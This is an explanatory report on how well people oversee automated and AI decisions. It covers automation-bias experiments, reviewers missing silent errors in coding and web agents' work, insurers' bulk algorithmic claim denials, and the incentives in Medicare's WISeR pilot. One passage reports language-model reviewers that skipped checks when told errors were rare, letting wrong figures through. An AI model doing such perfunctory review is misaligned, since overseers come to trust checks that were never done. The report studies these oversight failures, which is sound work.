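Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn first studied the general public, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew least were somewhat more likely to distrust it. Military staff might be more disciplined than the general public, or more inclined to trust equipment.

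Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Half of the recommendations were wrong. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the advice in these rounds was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for the public. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

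Training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, with 77 percent correct against the public's 52 percent, although the estimates adjust for this.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the figure for the public seems to include people whose first answer was already correct and who had no reason to change it. That figure is based on 1,592 trials, close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9, or 1,560).

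The task is also very different from military logistics. A cadet can compare a tail with a picture in seconds, whereas a supply officer who doubts an order has to look up stock levels, maintenance records and the unit's entitlement.

### Reviewing an agent's work

A person reviewing an agent's work may have to find one mistake in a long chain of steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant encountered correct code, code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and code with a silent defect that passed those checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some saw such evidence but misread it.

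A claims agent can make both obvious and hard-to-spot errors. If it enters a billing code that does not exist, the payment system rejects the claim and someone investigates. But if it reads the right kind of scan from the wrong patient's file, it may produce a plausible approval.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make such errors easier to find. Their agent browsed the web to answer questions and left a record of its steps and screenshots. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight of its answers, half of which were wrong. They used the existing display for four answers and a new one for the other four. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

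Accuracy was 73 percent with the old display and 77 percent with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The percentages and average confidence scores imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54 percent, with each display. Accuracy rose only because false alarms fell from two to none. When participants caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But when they missed one, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

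In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A list of sensible steps can hide a mistake in carrying one of them out. Mitchell and colleagues point to similar shortcuts among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

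The tendency to accept plausible work thus seems to carry over from single recommendations to agents, but there is little reason to expect reviewers to catch errors at the same rate. An agent's record contains more evidence than a bare score, and more places where an error could go unnoticed. In both agent experiments, people also judged finished work that they could still reject, which is not possible with a completed bank transfer.

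### What the measured rates imply

Experiments measure detection in different ways. *EduPanel* (2026) measured it by asking experts how much they agreed with ratings of teaching videos produced by a system of three AI agents. The experts objected to 44 percent of planted errors and 10 percent of correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, objecting to 29 percent of ratings that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off.

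| Reviewers | What counted as catching an error | Errors caught | Correct outputs judged wrongly |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Least experienced radiologists | Right rating despite a wrong suggestion | 20% | 20% |
| Most experienced radiologists | Right rating despite a wrong suggestion | 46% | 18% |
| Teaching experts | Disagreement with a planted error | 44% | 10% |
| Technology staff, old display | Rejecting a wrong answer | 54% | 8% |
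| Technology staff, new display | Rejecting a wrong answer | 54% | 0% |

None of these groups reached 70 percent. Suppose the insurer's reviewers performed like the teaching experts and every objection reversed a decision. Among 1,000 escalated claims with 120 errors, they would correct about 53 errors and reverse 88 sound decisions, leaving about 155 wrong decisions, compared with 120 without review. At the costs assumed earlier, the escalation threshold would rise from 4.2 to about 20 percent.

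Claims reviewers may well do better, because they apply written criteria to documents, while ratings of teaching leave more room for honest disagreement. The false alarm rate also matters a lot and is hard to measure in a small experiment. At the technology staff's detection rate, the threshold is about 15 percent if reviewers wrongly reject 8 percent of correct outputs and about 2 percent if they reject none. In the experiment, two answers accounted for that difference. A test of reviewers therefore needs many correct cases as well as planted errors.

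### Why reviewers miss errors

People who see the AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it, a tendency called anchoring. Anchoring may explain part of the gap between the radiologists, who saw the AI's suggestion while rating the mammogram, and the cadets, who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. But the tasks and participants differ too much to compare the two groups directly.

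The effects of time pressure are less clear. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 percent of cases the experts abandoned a correct first estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. A hurried claims reviewer may also not have time to open the documents at all, a problem this experiment did not test.

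Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target object missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, similarly found that people accepted more wrong advice from consistently accurate automation than from automation of varying accuracy.

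*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that language models reviewing drafts checked far less when they were told that errors were rare. Reviewers told that 3 percent of drafts were defective, when the true rate was 30 percent, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the finished documents contained a wrong figure. Reviewers told the true rate always checked, and no wrong figures got through. The study did not test people, but a vendor's claim of 97 percent accuracy could similarly discourage human reviewers from checking if the figure came from easier cases than theirs.

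Fluent explanations may also persuade people more than the evidence warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test it directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations in general do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. But in one controlled experiment, radiologists diagnosed more accurately when a language model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only an answer. An explanation is most useful when the reader can check it against something else, such as the image.

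### Judging first and forced pauses

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to keep people from quickly agreeing with an AI. Some of their 199 online participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this error, so an organisation that chooses software by staff satisfaction might reject the more effective version.

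Reviewers who judge first can also benefit less from good advice. The teaching experts in *EduPanel* could revise their own ratings after seeing the system's, but they adopted its view in only 16 percent of the cases where it was correct. Some had already given the right rating, and others may have been reluctant to abandon a judgement they had just made.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes combining separate human and AI judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice, and reports that this improves accuracy. A bank could have an analyst assess an alert without seeing the agent's proposal and send any disagreement to a colleague. But the analyst would have to investigate every alert in full, which would remove much of the labour saving.

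### Accuracy cues and links to evidence

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce automation bias without hiding the AI's advice. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

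The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Also, if the other models all fail to detect the error, the wrong recommendation gets a green light, and the reviewer has even less reason to question it.

Linking each conclusion to its source lets the reviewer check the conclusion against that source. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on a task that resembles claims review. A court may issue a default judgment when a person sued for a debt does not respond, and someone has to check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. Reviewers with an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unassisted reviewers and took over 25 percent less time. They made 62 percent fewer errors in checking the balance owed and 48 percent fewer in checking the debtor's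 address.

This result compares assisted with unassisted work and does not isolate cases in which the assistant was wrong, so it does not show how often people caught the assistant's errors. Still, it contrasts with the result for the web-browsing agent, whose new display also linked to evidence but did not help people catch more errors. Links may suit the legal task better because a reviewer can check an address against the linked document, while a web search can be wrong because of a page the agent never opened and so could not cite.

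### Second readers, planted errors and training

A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers miss different errors. Suppose each independently catches 44 percent of errors and objects to 10 percent of correct outputs. If either can overturn a decision, together they catch 69 percent of errors but object to 19 percent of correct outputs. If both must object, they catch 19 percent of errors and overturn 1 percent of correct outputs. Reviewers who see the same misleading recommendation tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain from a second reviewer is likely to be smaller.

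A Swedish trial used a predictive model to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) assigned about 80,000 women either to the standard two readers or to a system in which most scans had one reader and those with the highest risk scores had two. The AI-supported group had 44 percent fewer readings, and its readers found at least as many cancers. Selective escalation succeeded in this clinical setting, but the trial did not measure how often the second reader corrected the AI.

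These experiments use planted errors mainly to measure detection, but planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests replaying near misses, but does not test the idea. *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that tests with planted defects can overstate how many defects reviewers catch, presumably because planted defects are easier to spot than natural ones. Replaying the agent's own past mistakes would reduce that problem.

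Training has had mixed results. The cadets did well, but the doctors with AI training still followed wrong advice, and doctors in the later trial benefited from additional cues. Practice alone may not help. Researchers report in *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations over repeated interactions, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Training reviewers on the particular errors an agent makes, with quick feedback on each one they miss, may be more useful than a general warning about automation bias.

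### Quotas, careers and hundreds of similar cases

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* observes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. In many of the experiments above, 30 to 50 percent of the AI's outputs were wrong, and participants judged fewer than 20 cases. Each of the insurer's ten reviewers sees 100 claims a day, of which 12 contain errors. If the claims were chosen at random, only two would. The reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did because errors are rarer and the work is more monotonous.

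Participants in a laboratory experiment also lose little by disagreeing with the AI. If a claims reviewer needs an extra ten minutes to justify each rejection of the agent's recommendation, correcting 12 errors takes two hours of an eight-hour day. If she has a quota of 100 claims, she has to take that time from the other claims. Her manager may notice the unfinished claims long before anyone notices a missed error.

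Experiments rarely reproduce loyalty to an employer either. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They saw themselves as representing the employer and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A clinician who thinks an insurer's criteria are too strict may recognise that a refusal is harmful and still approve it because it is correct under company policy, in which case paying closer attention would not change her decision.

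In other respects, real reviewers have advantages over participants in experiments. They know the usual claims and the habits of particular providers, and can phone a doctor or ask a colleague. Appeals eventually reveal some of their mistakes. Years of relying on an agent could weaken these skills, and an hour-long experiment cannot detect that decline.

An insurer could test how workload affects its own reviewers by randomly giving some of them 60 claims a day and others 100, with equally difficult planted errors in both groups. With 200 planted errors in each group, the insurer could usually distinguish a difference between detection rates of 70 and 55 percent from chance. It would have to promise reviewers that their individual results would not affect their pay, because otherwise they might object to sound decisions to avoid missing a planted error.

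## Insurers' records: doctors signing off algorithmic denials

Laboratory experiments can't easily reproduce a reviewer's quota or loyalty to an employer, but lawsuits and investigations have made some health insurers' internal records public. The best-documented cases involve fairly simple technology rather than AI agents. Cigna's PxDx system and the policies of UMR, a claims administrator, consisted of fixed rules. UnitedHealth's nH Predict is a predictive tool that its critics call AI.

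### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how it worked, based on company documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna kept a list of the illnesses for which it accepted each test or treatment, and software compared each bill with the list. Cigna could pay automatically if the diagnosis matched; otherwise, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials electronically in batches, without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

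Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that rate. Cigna sent its directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

If 50 claims have the same mismatch, a doctor who knows the coverage policy could argue that she only has to decide once. But then she is approving the rule, and nobody is checking whether one of the 50 patients had a good reason for the test.

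The speed of the reviews also made it worthwhile for Cigna to deny cheap claims. Ordinarily, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it, and former executives said that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna therefore paid many cheap claims without checking them. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, which officials estimated would lead to 17,800 more denials and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would probably have cost more than that, so the denials were worthwhile only because the doctor's part in them cost almost nothing.

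Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, including some for unneeded or harmful care. He said reviewing each claim by hand would require many more doctors and add to the cost of medicine. He also said PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

One patient, himself a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the patient could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. PxDx checks bills after treatment, so the error did not delay the patient's care, but he needed two appeals to get the bill paid.

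Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. It said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. This is more than former employees described, but it doesn't include the patient's medical record.

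### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their health plans promised decisions by physicians and that California law requires them. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California narrowed the case in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to Cigna's summary of the ruling, the judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients identified nothing in their plans that required Cigna to cover the services or prohibited a system like PxDx.

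The judge also accepted that three of the six named patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, InsuranceNewsNet reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A patient who receives a denial letter may be unable to tell which system produced it.

The other three could continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties as the plans' administrator, and two of them could also continue with a claim under California's unfair competition law. Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used the software. Courthouse News quotes the judge's reply that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. This is one of the clearest judicial statements that a signature alone may not count as a doctor's decision. But the judge was deciding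 only whether the case could go ahead on the facts the patients alleged, and he made no finding about how long Cigna's doctors spent on claims or what they read.

One of the three remaining patients left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to apply to represent everyone affected. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for the end of November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and its lawyers share documents and witnesses with the California case.

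### Bulk denials at UMR

UMR, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processes claims for self-insured employers. In July 2023, the US Department of Labor sued it over denials affecting at least 2,136 employer plans. The allegations concerned two policies, neither of which needed a predictive model.

The first policy applied to emergency room visits. Healthcare Dive reports that, according to the department, UMR compared patients' diagnoses with lists of conditions it considered emergencies. Federal law instead uses a "prudent layperson" standard based on symptoms. For example, a patient with severe chest pain may reasonably go to an emergency room and then learn that she has heartburn. An insurer that considered only the final diagnosis would deny her claim.

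The second policy concerned urine drug tests. The department alleged that from 2015 to 2018 UMR "applied no standard and simply denied all the claims", as quoted in the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*. According to the complaint, UMR changed the policy only after it found that 98 percent of these emergency-room denials had been overturned on appeal. Appeals exposed an error that UMR's own process had let through for about three years, but only because some patients or providers objected.

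UMR agreed to settle in February 2025 for at least $20.25 million. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million* (2025) reports that patients would receive $68.85 for each covered drug-test claim, and up to $103.27 more if they submitted proper documentation. UMR also had to reprocess emergency room claims and pay a penalty of 10 percent of the total payments. The company said the settlement involved "administrative processes that are no longer in place", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*.

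### naviHealth and nH Predict

Patients leaving hospital after a fall or a stroke may need post-acute care in a skilled nursing facility, a rehabilitation hospital or a long-term acute care hospital. This care is expensive, and Medicare Advantage insurers usually require prior authorization for it. UnitedHealth Group owns both the insurer UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth, which manages post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. The company changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

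A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 describes a care coordinator completing nH Predict while a patient is still in hospital, "to determine optimal" placement afterwards. The presentation is among more than 280,000 pages that three large insurers gave to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose majority staff published their findings in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is a guide to help inform providers and families about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. Even if that is true, the tool could still influence refusals. A doctor who sees a forecast that a patient will need two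 weeks of nursing care may become more sceptical of a request for a third week. Assessing this influence would require data on how often doctors depart from the forecast and what happens to patients when they do.

### The Senate's figures on post-acute denials

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care prior authorization requests rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its 2022 denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was about nine times the 2019 rate. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied requests for post-acute care at about three times their overall denial rates, and Humana did so at more than 16 times its overall rate.

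UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its process in the same years, and in early 2021 it tested a model for authorizing requests. According to minutes of an internal meeting, requests were handled faster and there was "an increase in adverse determination rate" because the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. If that explanation was correct, the model had caught wrong approvals and the higher denial rate was an improvement by the insurer's criteria, but otherwise the model had led reviewers to refuse care that patients needed. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

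The figures do not show how much of the increase nH Predict caused. In the later lawsuit, a witness for UnitedHealth stated under oath that naviHealth does not use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, both of which the subcommittee included in its post-acute figures. The tool could have affected denials for skilled nursing facilities, but naviHealth also took over managing post-acute care during this period, so the software's effect is hard to separate from that of new staff and procedures.

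Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, with no known change in its software. The increase followed training sessions that emphasised the cost of this care and taught reviewers how to explain denials. The subcommittee did not find out how much Humana used predictive tools to deny requests. It said the data on all three insurers were troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible.

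The insurers told the subcommittee that only human reviewers could issue final denials, but the subcommittee warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp a recommendation, even if insurers use the software only to approve requests. It recommended that CMS, which runs Medicare, audit insurers whose denial rates rise sharply and expand its rules to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing reviewers.

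### The Lokken case

In November 2023, the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the companies used the nH Predict algorithm, rather than doctors, to refuse post-acute care. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare wrote in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the families argue that the company broke that promise.

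UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrower question of whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' own cases. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused, and its March *Order* (2026) requires the company to disclose to the families documents on how the tool works, what benefits the company expected and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of the performance evaluations and pay of naviHealth's care coordinators and medical directors, and of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict.

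These records could show whether reviewers had an incentive to follow the tool. For example, a bonus for keeping patients' stays close to the forecast would make a doctor's agreement much weaker evidence that the forecast was right. But the court did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code, so the families may learn why the company built nH Predict without being able to test its accuracy. UnitedHealth says thousands of medical directors and coordinators were involved in ending coverage for the proposed class, so practices may have varied.

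The case was still far from trial in August 2026. The families want compensation for premiums they say were too high for the service they received. UnitedHealth had asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The families argued in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the company had raised this defence too late. They still had to submit expert reports and ask the court to let them represent other members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a September deadline for their first expert evidence.

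### What reversed appeals show

In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about two new reports by the US health department's inspector general. The reports cover prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers processed in June 2024.

| Medicare Advantage requests, June 2024 | Result |
|---|---:|
| Rehabilitation hospital requests denied by UnitedHealthcare | 66% |
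| Average denial rate for the same care at 16 smaller insurers | 41% |
| Skilled nursing facility requests denied by UnitedHealthcare | 12.9% |
| Appealed skilled nursing denials that UnitedHealthcare reversed | 99.7% |

The senators wrote that the problem had, if anything, intensified. The evidence is thin for skilled nursing facilities, where the denial rate rose only from 12.6 percent in 2022 to 12.9 percent in a single month of 2024. More strikingly, some insurers denied rehabilitation much more often than others. The inspector general could not explain this gap, but said that those insurers might be applying coverage criteria in unusual ways. If UnitedHealth's sworn statement is true, nH Predict did not directly cause the company's high denial rate for rehabilitation hospitals.

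naviHealth also stood out. It denied skilled nursing care to nursing home residents nearly 50 percent more often than other Medicare Advantage insurers did. It refused these residents more than three times as often as it refused other members.

A reversal rate of 99.7 percent suggests that something is wrong with the first decision, but it is not the error rate for all denials. Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 200 of them wrongly. If 40 of the wrongly refused patients appeal and ten of the others do, an accurate appeals process will reverse 80 percent of the appealed denials, although only 20 percent of all denials were wrong.

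A low appeal rate can also hide many errors. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 50 of 1,000 patients appeal and all of them win, any number of the other 950 denials could still be wrong. Patients with small bills have little reason to spend hours on an appeal, and very ill patients may be unable to file one.

An appeal may also include documents that the first reviewer never saw, such as a therapist's notes, sent later by the hospital, that show why the patient needs nursing care. The original refusal may then have been correct on the evidence available at the time, although the reviewer could have asked for the notes before refusing. Some insurers may also concede appeals because contesting them costs more than paying. Self-selection alone is unlikely to produce a reversal rate as high as 99.7 percent, since at least a few people with weak cases would normally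 appeal.

Some figures for particular algorithms are even weaker evidence. Monahan notes that court filings allege reversal rates of 90 percent for some widely used coverage algorithms. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and even if the number is accurate, it has the same problems of selection and new documents.

Insurers can also change the reversal rate without making better decisions. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to choose doubtful denials to review again. It could also approve requests from people likely to appeal and refuse equally good requests from people unlikely to. Either practice would reduce the number of successful appeals, but only the first would necessarily reduce wrongful refusals.

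As with auto-cleared claims, the best check is to re-examine a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. In 2022, the inspector general reviewed individual cases from large Medicare Advantage insurers and found that the insurers had refused post-acute care that traditional Medicare would have covered.

### The insurers' case for automation

Insurers argue that these systems mainly help patients by approving routine requests quickly. Cigna says PxDx automatically pays claims with the correct diagnosis codes, so doctors see only the rest. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved or how many it sent for denial, so nobody outside the company can compare the benefit with the harm.

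The evidence that software saves reviewers' time is better. In UnitedHealthcare's tests, Machine Assisted Prior Authorization, which the company approved in April 2021, cut the average review by six to ten minutes. A doctor or nurse still had to verify that the main evidence was acceptable. A nurse with 30 requests a day would save three to five hours. Patients would benefit if she used the time to decide other requests sooner or to examine difficult ones more closely. If her employer gave her more cases instead, the queue might shrink, but her review of each case would not improve.

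Documents from CVS suggest that an insurer may want to limit automatic approvals because denials save it money. The company calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying prior authorization requests for inpatient care under Medicare Advantage. When it tested a model designed to maximise approvals, it found that the model approved too many cases the company thought it should deny, which threatened profits. In 2022, CVS gave lower priority to a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Some of the refused care may have been unnecessary, in which case avoiding it would benefit whoever pays for the insurance, but the savings figures do not separate those refusals from wrongful ones.

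### The 2025 pledge

In June 2025, dozens of insurers signed a six-part pledge, backed by the Trump administration, to make prior authorization easier. It included a promise that medical professionals would review refusals made on clinical grounds. The pledge is voluntary, unlike the state laws that require such a review.

Sausser and Rayasam (2026) report in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* that, a year after the pledge, some insurers said they would not carry out every part of it. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, reported that health plans had eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, an 11 percent reduction. That may benefit patients, who no longer have to wait for permission in those cases. But Greg Murphy, a Republican congressman and doctor who had helped announce the pledge, said that it had "no teeth" and that the situation had never been so bad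 for patients.

AHIP's count does not measure how clinicians review the denials that remain. Insurers could also easily keep their promise of medical review without changing anything. Cigna has said that a medical director already looked at each PxDx claim before approving the denial, and UnitedHealthcare told the Senate that people made all its final denials. Insurers would have to publish data from their review logs and the results of independent checks on a sample of denials to show whether the pledge improved those reviews.

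## Medicare's WISeR pilot: what the released records show

More is known about WISeR, a pilot in traditional Medicare, than about most private insurers' reviews, because public-records law applies to CMS, the agency that runs it. Before WISeR, traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorization. According to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*, it applied to less than 1 percent of 2023 spending under Part B, which pays for doctors' services and outpatient care.

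WISeR stands for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. Since January 2026, it has applied to 13 services in six states. The services include epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS considers them prone to fraud or overuse and potentially harmful to patients who do not need them. CMS assigned each state to a technology company. The Daily Journal lists Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma and Innovaccer in Ohio. Virtix Health reviews requests in Washington, and Zyter reviews them in Arizona.

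The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March for records of the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) described about 1,000 pages of them, including contracts, internal status reports and complaints from doctors' offices. In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages. EFF criticizes the pilot and chose which passages to highlight, but the documents came from CMS.

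Little is known about the companies' software. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026) describes WISeR as AI-assisted review that combines software with human clinical judgement. Innovaccer says it uses several AI tools, including some that read scanned documents and find specific information in patients' charts. Neither CMS's public documents nor EFF's account establishes whether any of the six companies uses an AI agent.

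### From request to appeal

Suppose a clinic in Ohio wants to give a Medicare patient an epidural injection. *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes three routes. The clinic can send a request to Innovaccer, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. It can also give the injection first and submit a claim afterwards.

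If the clinic asks in advance, CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives the company three days to decide, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient's life or health. Requests that go through the regional contractor can take longer. CMS wants automatic approvals "wherever possible". The clinic puts the approval's tracking number on its claim, and the contractor then generally pays.

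A licensed clinician must review every refusal, but CMS describes this review in two ways. The FAQ says that a clinician, "not a machine", makes any recommendation against coverage. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says the clinician's review serves "to confirm the request does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". A clinician could satisfy the second description by agreeing with a refusal the software had proposed.

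After a refusal, the clinic can add documents and resubmit the request as often as it likes. With each resubmission, the doctor can ask to discuss the case with one of the company's clinicians. The clinic can also give the injection anyway, after telling the patient that Medicare will probably not cover it. The regional contractor then denies the claim, and the clinic or the patient can appeal.

An appeal therefore requires a denied claim, and a provider can file a claim only after giving the treatment. A patient who cannot risk the bill goes without the injection and has nothing to appeal. Her only remedy is for the clinic to request approval again.

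If the clinic gives the injection without asking first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. A clinician must review every such claim, including those that meet the criteria, so the software cannot clear any of them alone. The patient does not have to wait, but the clinic may not be paid for the injection.

### What one refusal pays

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert. When a company refuses a claim, the averted spending is what Medicare would have paid for that service. When it refuses a request made in advance, CMS uses the region's average spending on the service. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and a quality adjustment that reflects the company's accuracy and timeliness. Its payment document gives no values for these and no equation. If the discount is a part of the savings that Medicare keeps before sharing the rest, the formula is

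**payment = averted spending × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment**

EFF has said that companies can receive as much as 20 percent of the savings, according to Courthouse News. Suppose a refused service would have cost Medicare $1,000, the discount is 10 percent, the payment rate is 20 percent and the company has a full quality score. The company would receive 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 1, or $180. EFF found in CMS's data reporting guide that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent, which would lower this payment to between $162 and $171.

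The company pays for the clinician's time. The table assumes $20 per review, as in the earlier claims example, and ignores other costs.

| What happens to the request | Payment | Cost of clinical review | Result for the company |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software approves it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Software proposes a refusal, but the clinician approves | $0 | $20 | −$20 |
| Clinician refuses, and the refusal stands | $180 | $20 | +$160 |
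| The same, with a 10 percent quality reduction | $162 | $20 | +$142 |
| Clinician refuses, but an appeal succeeds | $0 | $20 | −$20 |
| Clinician refuses, then approves a resubmission | $0 | $40 | −$40 |

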